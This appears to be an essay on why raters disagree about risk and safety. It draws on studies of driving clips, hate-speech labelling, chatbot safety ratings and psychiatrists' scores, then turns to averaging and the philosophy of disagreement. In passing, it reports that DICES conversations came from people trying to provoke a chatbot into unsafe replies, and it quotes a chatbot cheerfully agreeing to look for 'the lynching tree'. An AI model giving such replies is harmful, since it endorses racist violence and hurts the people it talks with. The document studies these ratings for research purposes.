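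*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* showed that severity counted for more than likelihood overall, but it did not show that people differ in how they weigh the two. The researchers averaged the answers for each clip before running the regression, and each clip had only about five usable answers. Each participant saw just one clip, so nobody could calculate separate weights for individuals. The result could have been the same if all the participants had used identical weights. A proper test of whether people's weights differ would need each person to answer all three questions about dozens of clips.

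Missing information may also have divided the raters. The clips stopped 0.4 seconds before the mishap, and only 61 of the 189 people who watched them expected one. The others may have rated the danger of some other emergency, or of a vague possibility, so two people with the same weights could have been rating different accidents.

Raters who are asked for a single rating of "harm" must also each decide how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. Kim and colleagues instead asked their raters for separate severity judgements of how urgently each prompt needed a response, how serious the legal consequences might be, and how much it could hurt a person. They chose not to combine these into one score, pointing out that dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, while denying someone the right to vote may pose no immediate physical danger.

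They also report that each rater gave the highest ratings to the categories that matched their own experience of disability. If so, people gave more weight to the harms they knew. But this can't have changed the order of the categories much, because the rank correlation still reached 0.99.

In companies, the weights may depend on a person's job. In *Risk variance* (Kurowski and Schunck, 2022), nine decision-makers discussed how their organisations assess IT security risks. One was a consultant who could not speak for a particular company, and the other eight had all seen risk assessments vary. Some contrasted finance chiefs, who wanted to cut costs, with security chiefs, who thought the spending was necessary. Another said that "sometimes business and sales tell you this is a must win", and that people then look at the risk differently.

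The variation occurred in companies that followed international standards as well as in one that improvised, which suggests that a standard procedure doesn't make people care about the same losses. But the evidence is a few people's recollections, with no ratings to check them against. The variation could also come from differences in knowledge, since a finance chief may know less about hacking than a security chief.

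### A vague question

Sometimes raters agree about what is in the scene but interpret the question differently. They understand "Is there a stop sign facing you?" in much the same way, but to answer "How good is the visibility?" each rater has to decide what to look at and how bad visibility must be to count as low.

In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), two experienced drivers labelled 200 dashcam images from the cars of elderly drivers. They worked separately, using the same manual.

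| What they judged | Possible answers | Images they labelled differently | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign facing the car | 2 | 4 | 0.927 |
| Traffic density | 4 | 37 | 0.688 |
| Visibility at the intersection | 3 | 87 | 0.325 |

Both people looked at the same images, so the images alone can't explain why they agreed more on some questions than on others. The number of possible answers can't explain it either, since they agreed more about traffic density, with four levels, than about visibility, with three. Most of the images had no stop sign, which makes chance agreement on that question more likely, but kappa corrects for this.

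Vagueness may explain the disagreement about visibility, since the manual gave a definite test for a stop sign, which had to be red, triangular, clearly visible and turned towards the car. But the visibility question was also harder in other ways. A single image doesn't show what is behind a hedge, and drivers can draw the line between "moderate" and "lowest" in different places. For one image of a busy junction, one driver answered "moderate" and the other "lowest". If most of the 87 disputes were like this, different cut-offs could explain them.

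Yoshihara and colleagues also gave each image to an AI rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten times. With only a bare description of the visibility question, it matched the human labels 21.7 per cent of the time. When the prompt described an example of every level, this rose to 57.0 per cent, about as often as the two drivers matched each other (56.5 per cent). The same change made much less difference for traffic density (from 53.5 to 67.1 per cent) and for stop signs (from 86.5 to 90.1 per cent). So the AI rater gained most from a fuller explanation on the question that most divided the people.

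The AI rater's visibility answers varied between runs for 36 images, and 15 of these were among the 87 that divided the drivers. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 16 images by chance (36 × 87 ÷ 200), so the overlap doesn't support the suggestion that people and the AI rater struggled with the same ambiguous images.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how instructions affect the way people label hate speech. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short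 definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This is the strongest evidence for any of the four mechanisms, because all the groups rated the same posts and the instructions were assigned at random. The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Raters given the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave personal opinions. They seem to have read the definition but still used their own judgement.

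However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness. Detailed guidelines clarify the question, but they can also replace a rater's own cut-off and weights by specifying where to draw the line and which considerations to ignore. A rater who privately finds a post harmless can still see that it meets the written criteria.

Guidelines can also be clear about some cases and vague about others. Kim and colleagues found that raters agreed least about answers that pitied disabled people (a kappa of 0.09) or ignored their disability (0.18), and most about physical harm and stereotyping. Since every category used the same rubric, they conclude that disabled people really do disagree about pity and that vague guidelines did not cause the low agreement. But a rubric can be clearer about physical harm than about pity. The low kappas also exaggerate how much agreement differed between categories.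 Disputes were most common, at 33 per cent, over the denial of rights and advice about identity, so the kappas for pity and for ignoring disability must be low partly because one label was much more common than the other.

In HealthBench, the wording of the criteria made only a small difference to whether physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the wording as factual, procedural or evaluative, and physicians split more often on criteria with more evaluative wording. But wording, criterion length and answer length together explained barely 1 per cent of the variation in whether they split. The three models agreed only moderately about which wording was evaluative (kappa 0.43), so the measure was imprecise. Even so, better wording alone would probably not have prevented most of the splits.

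### Telling the mechanisms apart

Any of the four mechanisms can produce the same split, such as three raters who say "safe" and three who say "unsafe". Asking the same raters further questions can narrow down the cause, because each mechanism should lead to different answers.

| Mechanism | Add the missing facts | Ask about likelihood and severity separately | Ask for a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
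| Different cut-offs | The split remains | Strict raters score higher on both | Raters agree |
| Missing information | The split shrinks | Raters differ, usually about likelihood | Raters disagree |
| Different weights | The split remains | Raters agree on both, but not on overall risk | Raters disagree, mostly about scenes where likelihood and severity conflict |
| Vague question | The split remains | The split shrinks if the new questions are clearer | Raters disagree if they understood the question differently |

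Adding context is the most obvious way to test whether raters disagree because they lack information or because they have different cut-offs for risk, but it is also the easiest test to misread. If raters learn that the pedestrian is waiting for a bus, nearly everyone will call the scene safe. Both explanations predict this, because the new fact supplies missing information and also moves the scene well below everyone's cut-off. A better test adds a fact that resolves the uncertainty but leaves the average rating about the same. For example, if raters had guessed that the car was travelling at anything from 20 to 40 kilometres an hour, telling them that it was travelling at 30 should bring their ratings together without changing the average much. If only their cut-offs differed, the split would stay as wide as before.

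*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) collected safety judgements on questions to a chatbot, each placed in a formally described context because a question that looks harmful on its own may be harmless in the right setting. According to the page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, the set has 450 questions, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. That is enough raters to measure a split well, but the contexts push each question towards an extreme, where people with different cut-offs would agree anyway. Contexts of intermediate risk would tell us more about what divides raters.

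Asking for likelihood and severity separately works best when each person also gives an overall rating, so that researchers can see how the parts combine. Participants in the micro-accident study answered all three questions, and the same design would only need to show each person many clips instead of one. Raters don't always agree more on separate questions. In DisaBench, alpha was between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three kinds of severity and 0.63 for overall harmfulness, although the severity scales had three points and the harmfulness scale had five.

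Ranking removes the need for a cut-off, since a rater can put three scenes in order without deciding whether any of them is unsafe. Raters should be able to declare a tie, because otherwise those who find two scenes equally risky will have to guess, and their guesses will look like real disagreement about the order.

Researchers can test whether a vague question is causing disagreement by randomly assigning raters different wordings, as Röttger and colleagues did. Their detailed guidelines changed several things at once, so a more precise test would explain only what "risk" means and let raters set their own cut-off.

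The cyclist and the parked lorry could involve all four mechanisms. A researcher might begin by telling the raters that there is a driver in the cab, to see whether the two camps' ratings converge. If they don't, the researcher can ask each camp how likely the door is to open and how badly the cyclist would be hurt. If both answer "one in a hundred" and "possibly killed", but one camp still rates the scene 2 and the other 8, their estimates match and the difference lies elsewhere. The researcher can then ask both camps whether the scene is riskier than the dense traffic. If they disagree, they are probably weighing a rare death differently, or one camp took "how risky" to mean "how likely". If they agree, they differ only in how they use the scale.

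## How much of the disagreement lies in the raters?

R1 gave the cyclist a 1 and R6 gave it a 9. R6 might be strict about everything (level noise), might have a particular dread of parked lorries (pattern noise), or might just have been in a bad mood that afternoon (occasion noise). The three terms come from *Noise*, a book about scatter in professional judgement by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021). Pattern noise covers only the stable differences that remain after allowing for average strictness. (The book often counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but it helps to keep them apart.) If each is a standard deviation, their squares add up to the average variance of the ratings of a scenario:

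variance = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Ideally, every rater should rate every scene, so that level noise can be separated from the other two. If R6 had rated only near-crashes and R1 only empty roads, R6's higher average might have come from the scenes. The six invented raters all rated the same five scenes, so their disagreement is easy to split up.

On average, the six ratings of a scene have a variance of 4.4. The raters' averages run from 3.4 to 7.0 and have a variance of 1.9, which leaves 2.5. But each rater's average covers only five scenes, so R6's high average comes partly from R6's reactions to the cyclist and the pedestrian. The usual correction multiplies the leftover variance by 5/4 (the number of scenes divided by one less than the number of scenes). This gives 3.1 for pattern and occasion noise together and leaves 1.3 of the original 4.4 for level noise.

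If each person rates each scene only once, we can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because we don't know whether R6 would give the cyclist a 9 again. Suppose all six people rate the scenes again a month later. Of the 30 ratings, 12 stay the same, 12 change by one point and 6 change by two. Both ratings in each pair contain occasion noise, so the variance of that noise is half the average squared change, or (12 × 1 + 6 × 4) ÷ 30 ÷ 2 = 0.6.

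| Kind of noise | Variance | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.3 | 30% |
| Pattern | 2.5 | 56% |
| Occasion | 0.6 | 14% |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest real counterpart, a collection of safety ratings called DICES. People tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and a large, varied group of raters judged its final reply in each conversation. In one part of the collection, 104 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses this part together with 990 further conversations, using a model with a separate term for each rater and each conversation.

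Their table seems to list the standard deviations in exponentiated form. If so, after converting them back, differences in safety between conversations account for about 32 per cent of the variance, and differences in strictness between raters (level noise) for about 28 per cent. Pattern and occasion noise make up the other 40 per cent. In HealthBench, by contrast, differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4 per cent.

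### The same rater, asked twice

Jackson and colleagues (2017) showed pathologists the same breast biopsies twice. On slides of atypia, the category with the least agreement in the study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

If every atypia slide in the study by Elmore and colleagues had received the average mix of diagnoses (35 per cent benign, 48 per cent atypia and 17 per cent DCIS), two pathologists would have disagreed 62 per cent of the time. This is a maximum, because differences between slides can only lower the figure. Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier diagnosis 47 per cent of the time. Assuming the pathologists in the two studies are comparable, this rough calculation suggests that at least three quarters of the disagreement about atypia would remain if the same person did both readings.

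This figure probably doesn't apply to easier slides. Atypia falls between two other categories, so a small change in judgement often changes the diagnosis.

Repeat ratings of risk itself are scarce. Yoshihara and colleagues repeated their traffic images for the AI rater but not for the two drivers. DICES may contain some human repeats, since Homan and colleagues mention that 13 people took part in both of the first two rounds, which covered the same 990 conversations. A typical rater judged about 330 conversations in one round and 345 in the other. If conversations were assigned at random, each of the 13 would have rated about 115 of them twice, giving about 1,500 repeats. That would be enough for a decent estimate of occasion noise, which their model doesn't separate from pattern noise.

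### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Raters may also differ because each has a stable way of judging. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue this about psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. They wrote messages in the voice of people with conditions such as depression, psychosis or ADHD, and collected 360 answers from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then scored every answer on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The ICC for one rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

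| Factor | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

In interviews afterwards, Rater A said they first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists follow coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more calibration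 would not make them agree.

The differences between raters are systematic. Two raters' averages over 360 answers differed by 1.69 points, which is too much to be chance. Across all the factors, Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent.

The reliability figures are weaker evidence than they look, at least for boundaries, where Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92 per cent). A rater who nearly always gives the same score can't help distinguish good answers from bad ones, and this lowers the ICC however the other two score. If Raters A and B had agreed perfectly about which answers were better and Rater C had given a 2 every time, the ICC would still have been only about 0.14, assuming the averages in the table and a spread like Rater A's. We can therefore infer little from the observed ICC of 0.087 about whether Raters A and B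 agreed.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. They point out that Rater C gave a 2 in 96 per cent of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but Rater C gave a 2 to almost everything. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from pairs of scores across the whole pool, including pairs of Rater C's own. Those pairs nearly always match, which lowers the expected disagreement and pushes alpha below zero. With squared distances, alpha would be about −0.1 if Raters A and B ranked the answers identically, and about −0.3 if their scores were unrelated. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the disagreement about boundaries is probably level noise.

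The rubric may have caused some of that gap. A score of 2 meant that the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never says it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater C looked for the explicit reminder, while Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. They may well disagree about what a chatbot owes its users, but they may also have scored differently because the rubric didn't cover such answers. Splitting the factor into two questions, one about disclaimers and one about overstepping, would help to separate these explanations.

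Rater C gave the most lenient harm ratings of the three, averaging 4.73 and 4.78 on scales where 5 means no harm. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' account of Rater C as the strictest throughout, who saw the answers as both more harmful and less adequate than the others did. Rater C could consistently believe that the answers were harmless but inadequate, but that is a different philosophy from strictness throughout. The high scores on the harm scales also suggest that few of the answers were dangerous, and a narrow range of scenarios lowers the ICC.

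Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the effect of a philosophy can't be separated from that of personal habit. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so the size of the occasion noise is unknown. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have been partly working out reasons for scores they had already given. A stronger test would be to have a few dozen psychiatrists state their approach before scoring, then check whether those who share an approach agree more with one another.

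### Age, gender, ethnicity and region

Several large studies have run this kind of test with demographic groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. The paper applies this ratio to the 350 DICES conversations and to D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) calculates the same ratio for DIVE, in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts.

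| Grouping | DICES (chatbot safety) | D3 (offensive posts) | DIVE (harmful images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 to 1.05 | 0.85 to 1.07 | 0.97 to 1.05 |
| Men, women | 1.07, 0.92 | 0.98, 1.02 | 0.98, 1.04 |
| Ethnicity | 0.87 to 1.14 | – | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| Region | – | 1.00 to 1.36 | – |

Most of these ratios are close to 1. In DICES, neither age nor gender made a statistically significant difference by itself. Even the largest ratio, for raters from sub-Saharan Africa, reflects a small difference in disagreement. Alpha was 0.142 among those raters and 0.104 between them and everyone else, which means they disagreed with one another about 86 per cent as much as chance would predict, and with other raters about 90 per cent as much.

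Combining characteristics gives larger ratios. In DICES, the ratio was 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed less with one another than with everyone else. But each of these groups had only nine people, so one or two unusual raters could shift the result a lot. In DIVE, the highest ratio was 1.39, for Black raters in the youngest age group.

Average ratings also differ little between demographic groups. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues compared how harmful raters personally found the images. A woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score than a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502 when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the images, perhaps because everyone was guessing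 at the same "other people".

The direction of the age effect differs between studies. Homan and colleagues found that older raters called conversations unsafe less often than younger raters did, but Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found that people over 60 rated online comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. They found no significant difference between men and women, but Black raters gave higher offensiveness scores than all other racial groups.

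Nearly all the variation is within demographic groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated how much of the disagreement about an item each demographic characteristic could explain. No single characteristic explained more than 1.7 per cent in DICES, 2.6 per cent in the comments that Pei and Jurgens used, or 6.2 per cent in D3. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent, and the rate for two raters from the same group differed by at most 3.1 percentage points from the rate for two from different groups.

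*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measured how much of the difference in raters' strictness their backgrounds explain. Across eight datasets, accounting for age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 5.25 per cent on average. Accounting for the region whose values they presumably shared, based mainly on where they were born or had lived, reduced it by 5.08 per cent. For the 990 DICES conversations, the demographic figure was 7.4 per cent. Differences in strictness, or level noise, make up about 42 per cent of the disagreement in DICES, so demographics account for about 3 per cent of all disagreement there. This fits the estimate by Wang and colleagues quite well.

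An effect that is small on average can be large on particular scenarios. In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Homan and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence in the United States makes this wide gap easy to understand, but race explains only about 11 per cent of the variance in these 48 raters' judgements. At these rates, a Black rater and a White rater would disagree about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for two White raters and 42 per cent for two Black raters.

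Who is on a panel can therefore change some labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five people. For 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters were likely to call the image unsafe when panels drawn from everyone else called it safe. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that in most datasets, about 10 per cent of items would probably seem unsafe to just one of up to four broad cultural groups. The estimate falls to about 3 per cent when they require more certainty. Some groups had as few as three votes on an item, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

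### Do experts agree more than lay people?

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each year, whereas lay people also responded to dread and the potential for catastrophe. These are differences between group averages, and experts can differ from the public on average while still disagreeing among themselves as much as lay people do.

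The safety experts' label in DICES also differed from the majority label of ordinary raters on 34 per cent of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30 per cent of all conversations), the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". But expertise doesn't always make raters stricter. In DIVE, raters trained in safety policy often passed images involving bias that the wider group found harmful. Neither comparison measures whether experts agree with each other more than ordinary raters do, and DIVE couldn't be used to test this fairly, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided the policy raters.

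Breast biopsies offer slightly better evidence. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, the three experts' first readings of atypia slides matched the reference diagnosis far more often than ordinary pathologists' readings did. But those experts had also set the reference diagnosis, so their readings were more likely to match it. Experts' agreement also varies greatly with what they judge. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

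Researchers could test whether experience changes how much drivers disagree by having novice and experienced drivers rate the same clips and comparing the spread of ratings within each group. Comparing only the groups' average ratings or reaction times would not answer this question. Experience could narrow the spread by teaching drivers to notice the same hazards, or widen it because each driver remembers different near misses.

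### Why studies give different shares to the raters

Some of the difference between studies arises because they report level noise as a share of different totals. In DICES, level noise is about 28 per cent of all variance but 42 per cent of the disagreement about the same conversation. The corresponding figures for HealthBench are 2.4 per cent and about 4 per cent, so a roughly tenfold gap remains whichever total is used.

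The task probably explains much of the disagreement. HealthBench physicians decided whether an answer met one written criterion. DICES raters answered 16 or more safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" classified the whole conversation as unsafe. That rule magnifies small differences in strictness between raters. Suppose one rater says "yes" to each of 16 questions 1 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, independently for each question. The first would call 15 per cent of conversations unsafe and the second 56 per cent.

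The percentage also depends on the scale used. Homan and colleagues assume that each label comes from a hidden, unbounded scale of safety, and the 28 per cent refers to that scale. It would be about 18 per cent if calculated from plain safe/unsafe labels, split evenly between the two, because such labels show only which side of the cut-off a rater's judgement falls on. HealthBench's 2.4 per cent comes from two-category labels like these.

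The share can change with the scenarios even if the raters stay the same. Leaving the empty road and the child out of the invented table raises level noise from 30 to 47 per cent of the disagreement, because strictness hardly affected the ratings of those two scenes. Choosing only disputed images, as in DIVE, may have a similar effect. At the opposite extreme, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that the content of tweets was the main source of variation in how people labelled them. The variance between tweets was 33.7, in a model that fixes the variance of the leftover noise at about 3.3.

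With a small panel, the result can depend on one person. Without Rater C, the largest gap between the psychiatrists' averages on boundaries would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69. A large panel doesn't help much if its members rate different things. In PRISM, one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, people rated their own conversations with chatbots, so a low score could come from a strict rater or a bad conversation.

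Researchers also decide who counts as a rater. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people from DICES after looking for those who answered too fast, repeated the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often. Rater C, who gave the same score to 92 per cent of the answers, might have attracted the same suspicion, but had a reason that emerged only in the interview.

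## Does a split mean that somebody is wrong?

Suppose a city films 10,000 cyclists passing parked lorries, and 20 of them hit an opening door. R1, who rated the cyclist scene 1, and R6, who rated it 9, now have no reason to disagree about how often such scenes end in a collision. They can still disagree about how risky the scene is, because R6 might count the fright of a near miss as a harm, or think that one death outweighs any number of bruises, and more film could not prove either view mistaken.

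A risk judgement has a factual part (how likely each outcome is) and an evaluative part (what counts as a harm and how much each harm matters). If two raters answer the same factual question differently, at least one of them is wrong. It is much less clear that either has to be wrong when they disagree about the evaluative part.

Even the factual part needs a question that specifies which group of scenes it covers. The city's rate of 2 in 1,000 covers all parked lorries. If a quarter of them have a driver in the cab, and only those lorries' doors open, the rate is 8 in 1,000 for occupied lorries and 0 for empty ones. A rater who says 2 and a rater who spots the driver and says 8 are both right about the group they have in mind, although the second figure is more useful to this cyclist.

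### Is there a fact about how risky something is?

Technical risk analysts mostly assume that a question about risk has a right answer. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), by the philosopher Hansson, describes their standard model, which combines objective probabilities, meaning frequencies or physical tendencies rather than degrees of belief, with an objective measure of harm, such as the number of deaths. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson quotes a typical example from Cohen. The worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally consider would kill 50,000 people, has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, and contributes only about 2 per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Since 50,000 ÷ 100,000,000 is 0.0005, in the model this meltdown is equivalent to one death per reactor every 2,000 years.

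The best argument for treating risk as objective is that people can miss it. The New Zealand drivers who never mentioned ditches or power poles were still in danger from them. If risk were only what people perceive, those drivers couldn't have overlooked any. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) argues that risk analysis is political, but it accepts that a corroding part or an unstable slope can cause harm before any analyst identifies it, and safety inspections would make little sense otherwise.

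A government that spends money on what people fear most may neglect what actually kills them. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* starts from evidence that people's perceptions of risk are biased, and assumes that policy should aim at their expected welfare rather than their preferences. But perceived risk still matters on this approach, partly because fear is itself a form of suffering.

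The opposing argument is that the facts don't determine which number to calculate. A twisting road 5 kilometres long might have 2 serious crashes per million trips, and a motorway 50 kilometres long might have 4. The twisting road is then half as risky per trip but five times as risky per kilometre. Both figures are correct, and more crash data won't show which one to call "risk". Troxell and colleagues give the example of a chemical store, which an analyst could treat as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater or a source of long-term exposure. Knowing the probability of each harm doesn't settle which should count for more.

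Even counting deaths involves a judgement. Cohen's calculation gives a death in a catastrophe of 50,000 the same weight as a death on its own. That may be right, but it is a moral view, not a measurement. Niklas Möller, in *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), argues that "risk" and "safety", like "cruel" and "brave", both describe and evaluate. Calling a junction unsafe usually implies that somebody ought to do something about it.

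A defender of objective risk can grant all of this and reply that values only affect which question an analyst asks, and that once the analyst has chosen "serious crashes per million trips", the answer is a matter of fact. Hermansson's *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"* (2012) replies differently. It concedes that every risk allows several descriptions and involves value judgements and emotions, but keeps objectivity as an ideal, defined in a more context-dependent way than "free of values". *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010) compares risk assessment with a model case of good science and finds values from outside science in both. If that is right, these values are no more reason to dismiss a risk assessment than to dismiss the science.

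A speaker on a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) finds it uncontroversial to call risk a "social construction" if "risk" means the results of a risk assessment, since an analyst has to judge, for instance, that the chance of a fatal accident is below 1 per cent. Saying that the physical danger is also a construction would be far more controversial.

In *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (2010), Hansson rejects both the view that risk is purely objective and the view that it is purely subjective. He argues that the main task is to identify the factual and evaluative components of each statement about risk. This seems right, but the components are hard to separate in a single rating. A rater who thinks the chance of a collision is 10 per cent may report 20, because they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The reported figure then combines an estimate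 with a value judgement, and nobody else can tell how much each contributed.

### Why the average can beat the people in it

For the factual part, the usual advice is to average the estimates. The justification is an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

(average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average)²

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus the variance of those estimates. (The variance here divides by the number of raters, not by one less.) Each rater's error is the difference between their estimate and the average, plus the difference between the average and the truth. When these errors are squared and added up, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average sum to zero.

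Say three raters put the chance of a collision at 10, 20 and 60 per cent, and the truth is 20. Their errors are −10, 0 and 40 points, so the squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 566.7. The average estimate is 30. The three estimates lie −20, −10 and 30 points from it, and the squares of those distances average 466.7. So:

100 = 566.7 − 466.7

The average is off by 10 points, and 10² is indeed 100.

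A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the mean rating can't exceed the raters' average squared error. The best rater can still be more accurate than the mean, and here the second rater was exactly right. Averaging is a good choice when nobody knows in advance which rater will be most accurate.

More disagreement does not necessarily make the average rating more accurate. If the third rater had said 90 instead of 60, the variance would have risen to 1,266.7, but the average squared error would have risen even more, to 1,666.7. The average rating would have been off by 20 points instead of 10.

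Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share. If the three original estimates were each 30 points higher, at 40, 50 and 90, they would disagree exactly as much as before, so averaging would still remove 466.7 from the average squared error. But that error would now be 2,066.7, so 1,600 would remain, which is the square of the average estimate's 40-point error. Hiring more raters with the same bias wouldn't remove it.

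Copying does similar damage. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 20 points, and *r* is the correlation between any two raters' errors. For *n* raters:

standard deviation of the average's error = 20 × √[*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*]

With 100 independent raters, *r* is 0 and the result is 2 points. If the raters copy one another, or all learned to drive from the same handbook, and *r* is 0.5, the result is 14.2 points, about the same as with two independent raters. Close agreement is good evidence only if the raters could easily have disagreed, because copying also brings estimates closer together and makes the group look better. The copying group's estimates of a scene typically have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 20 for the independent group.

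All of this applies only when there is a true value to estimate. If R1 and R6 accept the same collision rate and differ only over how much a rare death matters, the average of their ratings is a compromise. It might be fair, but the identity is no reason to call it more accurate.

### When an equal disagrees

Researchers can average ratings afterwards, but a rater who learns of a disagreement has to decide whether to revise their own rating. For example, R1 might put the chance of a collision at 5 per cent and then learn that R6, who watched the same clip and has just as good a record, put it at 25 per cent.

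According to the equal-weight view, yes. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that R1 should ask how likely R1 would be to be right in a dispute like this one, judging before thinking through the particular case. For two equals, the answer is one half, and the fact that R1's own reasoning still feels convincing doesn't change it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of two friends who each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are usually equally good at this, neither should stay confident. (If one of them had announced a share larger than the whole bill, the other could reasonably assume a slip.)

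The main objection comes from Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), which defends the steadfast view. Suppose the clip supports 5 per cent and R6 misjudged it. If both raters move to 15 per cent, R1 has abandoned a correct reading of the evidence because of R6's mistake. On the steadfast view, R1 can stay at 5 per cent and R6 should move.

The obvious difficulty is that R1 and R6 each think that they assessed the clip properly and the other did not. Elga strengthens the objection with a case in which R6 disagrees with R1 about 100 clips and concludes each time that R1 made a mistake. R6 could then cite those 100 "mistakes" as proof of being the better judge without having checked any outcomes, which can't be a legitimate way to find out who is better.

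For repeated estimates of something measurable, the equal-weight view has the stronger case because of the averaging identity. If two raters are equally accurate over a long series of clips, always meeting in the middle reduces their mean squared error by a quarter of the average squared gap between them. A defender of the steadfast view can answer that a policy that reduces error over many clips may still require R1 to believe something that the evidence about this clip doesn't support. This is true, but R1 can make little use of it without being able to tell which clips are the ones where meeting in the middle makes the estimate worse.

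Either way, raters should record their own answers before they compare notes. Otherwise each may sensibly move towards the others, and the researcher will have correlated estimates that look like independent agreement.

### Can both raters be right?

Raters who agree on how likely each outcome is and what injuries it would cause can still rank the cyclist and the crowded car park in opposite orders, because they give severity different weights. There may be no fact that shows either weight is correct.

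In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines the term as a situation in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. The standard example is taste, where one person thinks rhubarb is delicious and another thinks it isn't. The three psychiatrists' disagreement over chatbots' boundaries could be another case, if their clinical frameworks caused it.

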